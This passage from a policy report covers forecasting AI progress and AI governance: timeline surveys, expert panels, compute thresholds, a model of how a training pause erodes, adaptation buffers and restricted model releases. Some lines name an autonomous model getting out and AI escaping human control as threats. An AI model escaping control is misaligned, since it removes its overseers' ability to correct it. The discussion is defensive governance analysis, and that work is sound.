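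The designers of the wargames make more modest claims. Smith and colleagues recommend games for problems whose important factors and relationships are still unclear. They expect American AI policy to develop mostly through crises, so they think it useful to learn beforehand what officials would wish they had in a crisis. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the biases in their method and want teams in other parts of the world to build and run their own games. They also acknowledge that start-ups appear in their game only as outside shocks, and that the rise of companies publishing open models is difficult to represent.

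The experience of the game's designers is a warning against dismissing a scenario as too extreme. In 2019 they made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, partly so that players would take fast progress seriously and partly so that world politics would still look familiar when the most advanced systems arrived. By 2024 they had concluded that the game's faster pace was closer to what had happened than their own expectations.

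## Putting probabilities on pathways

The hospital backup system in the earlier example was worth buying only if the Open Frontier scenario had more than a 10 per cent chance. Scenario writers and wargame designers cannot supply that probability, so planners have to get it from forecasters or from measured trends. But most published estimates are about when AI will reach a certain level of ability rather than how likely a scenario is.

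### Surveys, crowds and trend lines

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues compare the main ways of estimating when AGI will arrive. Surveys of AI researchers draw on people who know the technology, and repeating a question every few years shows how opinion is changing. But changing a question's wording can move the answer by decades, and nobody can check the researchers' record on AGI because it hasn't arrived.

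The median expert forecast for AGI was 2061 in a 2016 survey, 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 in a 2023 survey, which were 45, 38 and 24 years away. Only the 2023 survey fits the common criticism that experts always place AGI 15 to 25 years away. The expected date barely moved for six years and then became 13 years earlier in one, which looks more like a reaction to ChatGPT than a habit of always predicting the same wait.

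Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus let large numbers of people estimate probabilities and revise them at any time. These forecasters have a good record on precise, short-term questions. Their median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. This is earlier than the dates from the surveys, partly because a platform needs a test that somebody can check, and the tests on Metaculus set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI.

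The way a group combines its answers also matters. Samotsvety, a small team of successful forecasters, drops the extreme answers and takes the geometric mean of the odds. If two people put the chance of Open Frontier at 1 per cent and 50 per cent, the ordinary average is 25.5 per cent, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9 per cent. The hospital would buy the backup system at 25.5 per cent but not at 9 per cent.

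Other forecasters estimate how much compute AGI would need and when somebody could afford it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, based such a model on the computing power of the human brain and other biological quantities. Her median forecast was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to them can shift the forecast by decades.

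Trend extrapolation needs fewer assumptions. If the length of task a model can complete is now $h$ hours and doubles every $D$ months, it reaches $H$ hours after

$$t = D \log_2 \frac{H}{h}$$

months. From METR's estimate of 12 hours for February 2026, a 40-hour working week is 12 months away if the length doubles every seven months, as it did on average from 2019 to 2025, and 7 months away if it doubles every four. A working year of 2,000 hours arrives in mid-2030 at the slower rate and in August 2028 at the faster one. Uncertainty about the rate therefore matters little for the next milestone and much more for later ones. The formula also assumes that the trend continues, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

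Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute and investment as robust signals and specific dates as weak ones. By "robust" they mean consistent and independent, not accurate in predicting when AGI will arrive.

### How RAND wrote its review

Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of the review's text. The RAND researchers supplied outlines, checked the drafts and revised them, often with the models' help. The researchers report that the drafts contained wrong dates, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist, so each co-author checked every reference before publication.

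The disclosure is unusually detailed, so readers know what to look for. Small inconsistencies remain, such as one chapter that puts growth in compute for frontier models at four to six times a year while the appendix puts it at four to five, but nothing important depends on the difference. The overall judgements are harder to check, because the researchers did not search the literature systematically. The companies that made the models also have a stake in how people see AI progress. The researchers noticed no consistent bias in the models' errors, but accept that several models could share a blind spot.

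### Asking what a rule would change

Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions, about how an outcome would differ under different policies, because a date for AGI does not show whether a particular bill would help. Suppose forecasters think a rule would lower the chance of a £10 billion loss from 6 per cent to 4 per cent. By their estimate, the rule would prevent £200 million of losses on average, which a minister can compare with the cost of the rule.

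Conditional forecasts can mislead, though, because governments do not pass rules at random. In the made-up example below, there is a 30 per cent chance of a serious AI incident, and legislators are much more likely to pass the rule after one.

| | Chance that the rule passes | Chance of later harm without the rule | Chance of later harm with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident (30%) | 60% | 30% | 20% |
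| No serious incident (70%) | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| Both cases combined | 25% | 10% | 16% |

The rule cuts the chance of harm by a third whether or not there is an incident. But when the two cases are combined, harm is more likely with the rule than without it, because the rule mostly passes when the danger is already high. A forecaster would be right to put the chance of harm at 16 per cent if the rule passes, but a minister could not infer from this that the rule is harmful.

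One way around this is to ask about two futures that are alike until the vote, such as one where the bill passes the Senate by a single vote and another where it fails by a single vote. Only one of these futures can happen, so nobody can directly score the difference between the two forecasts.

### The 2023 workshop

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had just called for a six-month pause in leading AI development, held a two-day workshop to forecast the effects of policies. About 20 professional forecasters and specialists in AI and AI policy took part. The goal was to find the policies that would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not pursue the goals people intend. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the results.

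The organisers began with four scenarios for 2030. These differed in how fast AI advanced, whether one actor or several led, and whether companies and countries cooperated or competed. Specialists listed developments that would push the world towards each scenario, and the organisers ranked them. For the most important twenty or so, the organisers identified relevant US policies or agreements between AI companies and wrote forecasting questions. Mixed teams, each with at least one professional forecaster, then answered the questions.

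In a story one group wrote for a scenario called "Pause Perdures", OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025, and in 2026 terrorists use a model of that level to blackmail politicians in several countries. The scandal leads to a treaty banning training runs above about $10^{28}$ operations. The date for GPT-5 was close, as OpenAI released it in August 2025. But the story places China at least five years behind, without a model as good as GPT-4, a level DeepSeek had passed by January 2025.

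Metaculus reports that participants were most optimistic about two policies. The first was restricting API requests (those that customers' software sends to a model) that could lead an AI system to improve itself repeatedly. The second was export controls on trained models, which participants thought might hamper open-source efforts to build and spread powerful AI. The two policies are linked, because a developer cannot restrict requests to a model that people have already downloaded. API restrictions therefore looked more useful in the world of "Pause Perdures", which had only a handful of closed developers, than they do after the release of GLM-5.3.

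The workshop also considered policies on AI hardware. The forecast probability that more than ten actors would be at the forefront in 2030 was 51 per cent in one case and 68 per cent in the other. An actor counted as being at the forefront if it had used at least a tenth as much training compute as the first transformative AI system.

On average, only five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus reports the median. If five participants were a random sample of experts, there would be about a 94 per cent chance that the median view of all experts lay between their lowest and highest answers. That range can be wide, and one person can shift the median a lot. If the answers were 2, 5, 10, 30 and 60 per cent, the median would be 10 per cent, but it would rise to 30 if the person who said 5 said 40 instead. Metaculus advises readers to treat the forecasts as having low to moderate resilience.

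### The forecast of American inaction

Participants also thought meaningful US policy action on AI was unlikely before 2027, though more likely if an AI incident happened first. Aldred published this on 16 May 2023. Five and a half months later, without any major incident, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that imposed reporting duties on developers.

The forecast failed almost immediately if the order's mandatory reporting counts as meaningful action, but the order does not count if the government has to limit what developers may build or release. The export controls on model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 were closer to what the participants wanted, but never took effect. President Trump later revoked the order, and Congress had not passed a safety law for frontier models by early December 2026. The participants seem to have been too pessimistic about whether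 the US government would act, but roughly right that its actions would have little lasting effect.

Later forecasts on the Metaculus website defined the government action more precisely. In January 2025, users answering *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026?* gave an 89 per cent chance that the US would bar at least some entities from receiving trained models, but only 3 to 5 per cent to the most sweeping restrictions. In December 2024, a much smaller group answering *Will the US restrict use of generative AI via API before 2026?* gave a 35 per cent chance that it would deny some entities the use of generative AI through an API. The government blocked foreign access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, about six months after that question's deadline. A forecaster who had expected such a step would get no credit for it, although a company that had prepared for one would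 have benefited from the warning.

### What expert panels think

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same group of experts repeatedly to see whose views change and whether they change for good reasons. In the first results, from November 2025, the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. A median alone would not show how much the experts disagreed about whether AI would, by 2040, solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of them gave at least an 81 per cent chance, and another quarter gave 30 per cent or less.

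In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts, run in late 2025. The experts gave probabilities for five levels of harm from 24 kinds of risk over the next five years, first assuming that governments and companies carried on as before and then assuming that they adopted "pragmatic mitigations". The worst level, catastrophic, included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy.

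If nothing changed, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest published figure for the top risks was an average of 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons. With mitigations, all 24 risks stayed above 5 per cent, and five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

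These numbers are hard to take literally. If the risks were independent, a 5 per cent chance for each would mean a 71 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030, even with mitigations. The categories overlap, which lowers that figure, but experts who consider 24 risks one at a time may also overestimate the probability of each. The threshold matters too, because a hundred billion dollars in damage, less than Hurricane Katrina caused, is much easier to reach than a million deaths.

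Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. The ranking of risks is probably more useful than the percentages. Policymakers need this kind of comparison between two futures, but it groups the mitigations into a package, so it cannot show what any single rule would achieve.

### Which way forecasters have erred

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

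$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Somebody who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. A forecast of 10 per cent for something that then happens scores 0.81, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply.

Some forecasts about AI can now be checked against what happened. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports that in 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extrapolated the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and predicted that one would overtake the best human player in 1997. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, that year.

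More recent forecasters have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. From 2021 to 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of scores on AI benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition math problems. The actual scores fell at the far upper end of what both AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had thought possible. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt did best. In the second year, AI researchers' calibration improved, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

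People also err in the other direction. Many early predictions of human-level AI have already failed, and an analysis of 95 such predictions found that experts' predictions looked no different from amateurs'. The *AI 2027* team first found that reality was moving at about 65 per cent of their story's pace. In a METR experiment with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower.

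The evidence therefore supports raising forecasts of benchmark scores a year or two ahead, where recent forecasters have been too cautious. It is much weaker support for making every AGI forecast earlier. Benchmark scores can rise faster than useful ability, for instance if a model has seen some of the test questions in training. Few forecasts have resolved, and they cover the same few years of rapid progress, so one surprise could have made many of them wrong at once. None of them concerns how much harm a capability causes, which is what a minister most needs to know.

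Better short-term evidence may not settle the larger disagreement either. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which people worried about AI and sceptics spent months trying to find out why they disagreed. The median pair's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by 22.7 percentage points. The participants looked for events by 2030 that would narrow this gap, and expected one of the best they found to narrow it by only about 1.2 points. Officials who postpone a decision until the experts agree could therefore have to wait beyond 2030.

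### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can affect the event it is about. Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling became a planning target for the semiconductor industry, and Moore came to regard it as more or less self-fulfilling. Forecasts of AGI may work similarly if they attract money and staff, or convince a government that a rival is about to build AGI first. The AI companies that spend the most often make the boldest forecasts, and their forecasts and spending can reinforce each other. Their huge spending may therefore not be independent evidence that AGI is near, though some people treat it that way.

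A warning can also prevent what it predicts, as Kennedy hoped his nuclear forecast would. Suppose the chance of a serious attack on hospitals is 30 per cent if nobody expects one, and a published forecast $f$ leads hospitals to take precautions that lower the chance to

$$p = 0.30 - 0.5f$$

If a forecaster publishes 30 per cent, the precautions that follow cut the real chance to 15 per cent, and the forecaster looks alarmist. Only a forecast of 20 per cent stays correct after publication, but it prompts fewer precautions and so leaves the hospitals in more danger. Forecasters who care about the outcome therefore have a reason to overstate the risk, until officials notice and stop listening.

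Nobody knows the size of this effect, so forecasters cannot simply correct for it. They can instead state what they expect with and without the precautions, as with the nuclear forecasts.

### What to keep private

The 2020 study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a small Delphi panel to decide what researchers on AI forecasting should work on. The experts rated topics for importance from 1 to 5, and gave their highest scores to checking whether forecasts are accurate (4.62) and making them useful to decision-makers (4.54). They gave 4.17 to information hazards, the harm that comes from publishing true information. Only eight to ten people scored each question, so the differences mean little, but the scores show that the experts wanted both more testing and some caution about publication.

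There are good reasons to keep some analysis private. An estimate that a criminal group could soon carry out a certain attack for $5,000 may give the group the idea, and a detailed account of how a rival could catch up may help the rival do so. Even a cautious government forecast that another country is close to a breakthrough could speed up a race if it leaked without its caveats.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. The most influential compute models of AGI are public, yet few people have tried to reproduce them. Errors in a private model are even harder to find. Outsiders also need to know who paid for the evidence. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Partial secrecy can be worse than full secrecy or full disclosure, as when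 Kennedy gave the public his alarming nuclear numbers but not McNamara's doubts about motives.

AI companies privately hold some of the best evidence, such as how much of their own research AI systems carry out. Sarma and colleagues consider this the most relevant early sign of rapid progress. They suggest that companies record it in a standard form that they could later share securely with regulators or trusted evaluators.

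The case for publishing forecasts is strong for dates, broad trends and the expected effects of laws, because these give an attacker little help and other people can correct them. It is much weaker for the details of a particular attack. Forecasters who withhold those details should still show them to independent reviewers with security clearance and deposit a dated copy that can be opened later, so that others can check any claim that the forecast was right.

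## Which safeguards remain possible as AI spreads

A forecast that a dangerous capability will arrive in 2028 helps a minister only if some safeguard can be ready by then. Safeguards take time to build, and some become impossible after certain events, such as the publication of a model's weights. Governments planning for AI therefore need a timetable for safeguards as well as capabilities.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option of restraint

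In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI examines whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to do so in a few years. The regime he considers would ban training runs above a compute threshold. States would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that makes the threshold less effective, and verify one another's compliance. He lists 15 developments that would make such a regime harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

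| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new production | |
| Training thresholds | | Developers can train across many small clusters; limits on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods or longer running times replace large training runs |
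| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; its weights get out; an autonomous model gets out |
| Political feasibility | AI companies gain influence; states refuse verification; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics shifts, for instance through a US-China war | |

Barnett also notes which developments may cause others or make their effects worse. For example, untracked chips make algorithmic progress harder to manage. Suppose smugglers have hidden 5,000 H100 chips from every government, and training a dangerous model takes $10^{27}$ operations. In three months, those chips can perform about $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, far too few. But if algorithms improve sixfold a year, the same chips will be enough for a three-month training run in a little over two years. With 50,000 untracked chips, it would take about one year to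 reach that point. Algorithmic progress may then lead to a dangerous model, which may then be released.

Barnett thinks a dangerous model is almost impossible to undo because nobody can prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. Training creates many copies on different chips, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. A model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so governments would then have to monitor small clusters as well as large data centres.

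The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and Barnett accepts that the developments have no clear points of no return. Nobody knows, for example, how many untracked chips would be too many. He concludes that governments should act early, starting with steps he thinks would impose relatively little burden, such as tracking chips and requiring developers to report capabilities and incidents. But not knowing the deadline can justify acting at almost any date, so the burden of each step matters. Reporting takes little effort, but limiting direct chip sales to small buyers, which he also suggests, would make universities and small companies depend on a few cloud providers.

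Most of these mechanisms are for governments that want a high level of assurance. Barnett notes that they matter less for rules based on liability or company reports, which include many of the American bills of 2026.

### Why compute thresholds lose force

Large training runs are easy to detect and measure, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, so a compute threshold is a quick way to identify potentially dangerous systems for closer attention. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts that thresholds do this imperfectly.

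A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate at identifying dangerous models over time. Better algorithms let some of them fall below it, and growing budgets push more models above it, including many that are no longer among the most capable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above $10^{26}$.

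Researchers disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes one that rises so that it covers only a few frontier systems. Barnett wants it to fall as dangerous models become cheaper to train. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner makes a distinction that explains the disagreement. Some policies have a *frontier target*, the most advanced systems at any time, while others have a *fixed-capability target*, such as any model that could help a novice hack a power grid.

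A single compute threshold cannot track both the frontier and a fixed capability for long. If compute for the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the threshold for the frontier has to rise fivefold each year, while the threshold for a fixed capability has to fall to a sixth. Two thresholds that both start at $10^{26}$ would be at $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ and $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ after two years, about 900 times apart.

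Legislators therefore have to say which target they mean before they update a threshold. They also need a fast legal procedure and a way to choose the new number. The EU has the procedure, since the Commission can change its threshold by itself. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that this power does not settle how a panel of experts would choose the number, and the AI Act contains no formula for it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a proposal to raise the EU threshold to $10^{26}$ and review it periodically, which would suit a frontier target.

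A fixed-capability target needs more evidence. Every year, regulators would have to test models of different sizes for the dangerous ability, then lower the threshold to the smallest training run that produces it. A regulator that hears only from developers above the threshold cannot do this, because the models it needs to find are below the threshold. Ansari adds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical way to check them. Eventually the threshold would fall low enough to cover people whom no government wants to supervise.

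Even a perfectly updated training threshold would leave some gaps. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing thresholds put no duties on *inference*, the running of a trained model. It also cites four ways a developer can reach frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, or running one with much more compute than usual, which needs no extra training.

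### How a pause runs out of time

Governments might agree to stop training better models altogether. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why such a pause gets harder to keep the longer it lasts. One of its examples is a proposal from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China halt frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040.

In the model, a follower starts six months behind the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it makes 81 per cent of its initial progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. During a mutual pause, neither country improves its models, but both keep adding chips, so their compute doubles every six months. If the follower starts cheating after one year of the pause, it catches up in 8.6 months, and if it starts after two years, it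 catches up in 5.7 months, though the visible gap in capability has not changed.

The leader has to discover the cheating within that time. Let $w$ be the time available, in months, and $m$ the intensity of monitoring, measured as the rate of findings per month when someone is cheating. The chance of catching a cheat in time is $1 - e^{-mw}$. Monitoring has to be intense enough to make cheating a bad bet, but cheap enough that both countries still prefer the agreement to a race. These conditions give

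$$\frac{\xi}{w} \leq m \leq m_{\max}$$

where $\xi$ measures how tempting it is to cheat and $m_{\max}$ is the most monitoring both countries will pay for. With Gan's values of $\xi = 0.383$ and $m_{\max} = 0.0556$, the agreement needs a window of at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that 18.9 months into the pause.

The date depends heavily on the inputs. Cooperation lasts until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but cannot begin if it costs twice as much. If compute doubles every three months, cooperation lasts until month 10.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5. If two countries have equal compute but one is six months behind, they could not start an agreement at the original monitoring cost, because the country that is behind could catch up in 4.4 months.

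Gan chose these inputs for illustration and does not present the dates as estimates of how long a treaty would last. The amount of monitoring that deters cheating in the model would still fail to catch a cheat in time in 68 per cent of cases. This much monitoring may deter a government that weighs its chances as the model assumes, but a more reckless one might cheat anyway.

The general result is more certain than the date, because it assumes only that compute keeps growing during the pause and that more compute lets a party that cheats move faster. An agreement that also limited new chips would delay the date, which is another reason to track chip production. The extra time must also be useful, but Gan notes in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides.

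Some tools for monitoring AI development already exist, but others would take years to build. Cloud companies' billing records already show who rents large amounts of compute. Software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against people trying to hide what they are doing. Chips that securely count their own operations do not exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and making them widespread another four. On that estimate, chip makers would have to start between 2027 and the middle of 2029 for the chips to be widespread in time for a pause in 2035.

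### Adaptation buffers

Toner thinks governments should use the adaptation buffer to strengthen defences, since they can see from a frontier model roughly what attackers will soon have. She thinks trying to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists indefinitely is the wrong goal. She compares it to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where building one took less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

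Delaying the spread, for instance by keeping new models private for a while, lengthens the buffer. So does forecasting specific capabilities earlier. Toner's example of such forecasting is a trial that measures how much a model helps novices make a biological weapon. A clear warning from the trial starts the buffer before the capability has fully arrived.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what defenders could do with the time. It divides the path to harm into five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Measures at the first two steps change the technology or its availability. Measures at the last three, which the paper calls avoidance, defence and remedy, reduce the damage from a capability that has already spread. The table applies these categories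 to a ransomware attack on a hospital.

| Step | Type of measure | Example | Still works once the weights are public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Change the model | The developer trains it to refuse to write exploits | No, users can remove the safeguard |
| Diffusion | Limit access | Only approved defenders can use it | No |
| Use | Avoidance | Countries cooperate to prosecute ransomware gangs | Yes |
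| Initial harm | Defence | The hospital fixes its flaws first | Yes |
| Impact | Remedy | Backup systems keep the wards running | Yes |

Bernardi and colleagues want governments to repeat a cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring whether it worked. They offer their examples as prompts for planners and make no claim about how well each would work. A health ministry could therefore use the framework to notice that it has no plan for restoring its systems, but not to decide whether to spend money on backups or patching.

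Adaptation may come late because officials, companies and the public have to recognise the danger, organisations need money and staff, and some measures require several countries to act together. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were well understood. But two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, began paying for work to harden critical infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws were widespread.

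### When the work has to begin

The length of the buffer determines when defenders must start. Suppose a defence takes $D$ months to put in place and the capability lag is $L$ months. If the capability first appears in a frontier model at time $t_0$, it becomes widely available at $t_0 + L$. Work on the defence must therefore begin by

$$t_{\text{start}} = t_0 + L - D = t_0 - (D - L)$$

With a lag of four to seven months, work on a defence that takes 18 months has to begin 11 to 14 months before the capability first appears. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, that would have been between February and May 2025. Work on a law that took three years to pass would have to begin 29 to 32 months ahead.

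The danger is hard to see 11 to 14 months in advance. AISI estimated that the length of cyber task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If so, the best model 11 to 14 months earlier can handle tasks only a fifth to an eighth as long, and an official who waits for a convincing demonstration will start about a year late.

If forecasters give $W$ months' warning before the capability appears, the defence is ready in time when

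$$W + L \geq D$$

Better forecasts raise $W$, controls on access or chips may raise $L$, and preparation lowers $D$. Gaining a month through any of the three has the same effect in this formula, but some are easier to change than others. A hospital that has already listed its equipment, tested its backups and agreed on who can take a system offline can shorten $D$ without knowing which model will attack it. Raising $L$ usually requires other developers or states to cooperate.

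Starting a defence late can still be worthwhile. Replacing half of a hospital's old servers removes some of the danger, and attackers may need months to learn to use a new model well. The rule does not account for this because it treats wide availability as a single date and assumes that a defence is useless until it is finished.

### What the restricted releases achieved

Anthropic used the buffer in much the way Toner suggests when it restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview. Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

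Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the project's first partners. Choosing them was a sensible way to reach many people quickly, because a flaw fixed in Linux or in Apple's software protects everyone who installs the update. It did less for a hospital with specialised or outdated software that none of these organisations maintains.

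Finding software flaws has proved faster than fixing them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that almost none had been patched, and criticised the company for withholding details that would let others check its claims. Anthropic later said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them and deploying the patched software.

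The count of ten thousand therefore shows how well the model could search, but it is a poor measure of how much safer anyone became. A better measure would be the share of affected machines that had the fix installed by the time attackers could download a similar model. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in late August, so defenders had about 20 weeks from the launch of Glasswing. They had somewhat longer if Barry was right that GLM-5.3 was closer to the previous generation of closed models.

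Schneier also denies that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers could already have done much of this work with public models, and the buffer for that skill was shorter than 20 weeks. AISI's April tests measured whether the model could carry out a long attack on a network, so they do not show whether he is right.

OpenAI also restricted the release of GPT-6 Astra, but it is too early to tell how long that advantage will last. Haigh, of the NCSC, expected open-weight models with comparable cyber skills during 2027. A defence that takes 18 months to build would be ready in June 2028 if work began when AISI published its results on 1 December 2026. Defenders who have not started preparing for this capability will have to rely on measures they can finish in a few months.

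In both cases companies decided which defenders got help first, so a government that wanted hospitals included would have had to ask before the launch. Shaw, Herzog and Potter warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that frontier laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations.

### Restraint and resilience

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that trying to stop the spread of AI would be burdensome and achieve little. They prefer resilience, a system's ability to withstand and recover from harm. AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, they say, and capable rivals can match the most advanced models within months. To contain a capability, governments would have to restrict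 open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers, and a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat the effort.

Kapoor and Narayanan are open to some restraints. They call export controls on chips a modest intervention, and think that well-run tests before release could give defenders more time. They set a higher bar for measures that act on predicted harms, restrict people who are not responsible for those harms, or bypass normal lawmaking.

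The main precedent cited is software that automatically searches for flaws. For years, such tools have worked at a scale no human can match, and anyone has been able to download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing.

The precedent fits a company that writes its own software much better than it fits a hospital that buys software and may have no access to the code. Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this objection. They say AI may upset the balance between attack and defence, as computer viruses did for a while, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They also concede that an attacker can cause harm without the slow organisational changes that delay ordinary businesses. They call Project Glasswing important but insufficient.

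For some harms, attackers have an even greater advantage. An attacker who releases a dangerous virus has to succeed only once, while a new vaccine takes months to develop, test and distribute. Resilience can still help, because attackers need materials, equipment and practical skill, and suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA. But if the first attack is catastrophic, a society cannot learn how to defend itself from repeated small ones.

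Toner also limits her argument to misuse by people. She doubts that gradual adaptation would protect anyone from AI systems that are more capable than humans and escape their control, because people have no experience with that problem. She is also pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. Barnett's case for keeping restraint possible is more convincing for these dangers, because nobody yet knows what defence to build. Even so, tracking chips in large data centres would serve that goal better than trying to keep every capable model from the public.

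The evidence from 2026 favours resilience against cyberattacks, supported by short delays. Access restrictions gave defenders about five months, but what they could do in that time was limited because they had to verify and install repairs. A longer delay would have helped only if somebody had used it to repair the systems of hospitals and water companies.

But resilience needs money and competent administration from many organisations, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at providing them. Writing before the midterm elections, they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency and audits. Restrictions on a few AI companies are easier to impose, which helps explain why governments are drawn to them. A minister who rejects restrictions because resilience works better also has to fund hospital repairs, more than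 a year before the attacks if the repairs take 18 months.

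## Choosing policies that hold up across scenarios

A minister who has to pay for hospital repairs more than a year before the attacks cannot wait to see how AI will spread. In the traditional "predict, then act" approach, analysts combine the evidence into a best estimate of the future and recommend the policy that does best in it. This works well when the prediction is accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise, according to *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013), officials may argue about projections instead of solutions, or choose a policy that fails when the future differs from the prediction.

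Robert Lempert and other researchers at RAND developed an alternative called *robust decision making* (RDM). *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes its aim as making better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts test a proposed policy across hundreds or thousands of possible futures, find out what the futures where it fails have in common, and revise the policy. They are looking for a *robust policy*, which performs acceptably across many futures, even if it is best in none.

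### A water plan in 200 futures

In 2005 a water agency in a fast-growing part of southern California wrote a 25-year plan that relied on pumping more groundwater and recycling much more wastewater. The plan left out climate change. Two years later, RAND used a computer model to test it in 200 futures, which differed in climate, economic conditions and how well the agency carried out the plan. RAND counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

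A statistical search showed that these failures mostly occurred when three things happened together: rainfall dropped by at least 10 per cent, at least 3 per cent less of it seeped into the region's aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. RAND then tested a version with the same early investments. In this version, the agency would compare projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap exceeded a set limit. It failed in about 30 futures. The agency also chose to add more recycling and water storage, which reduced the failures to 25.

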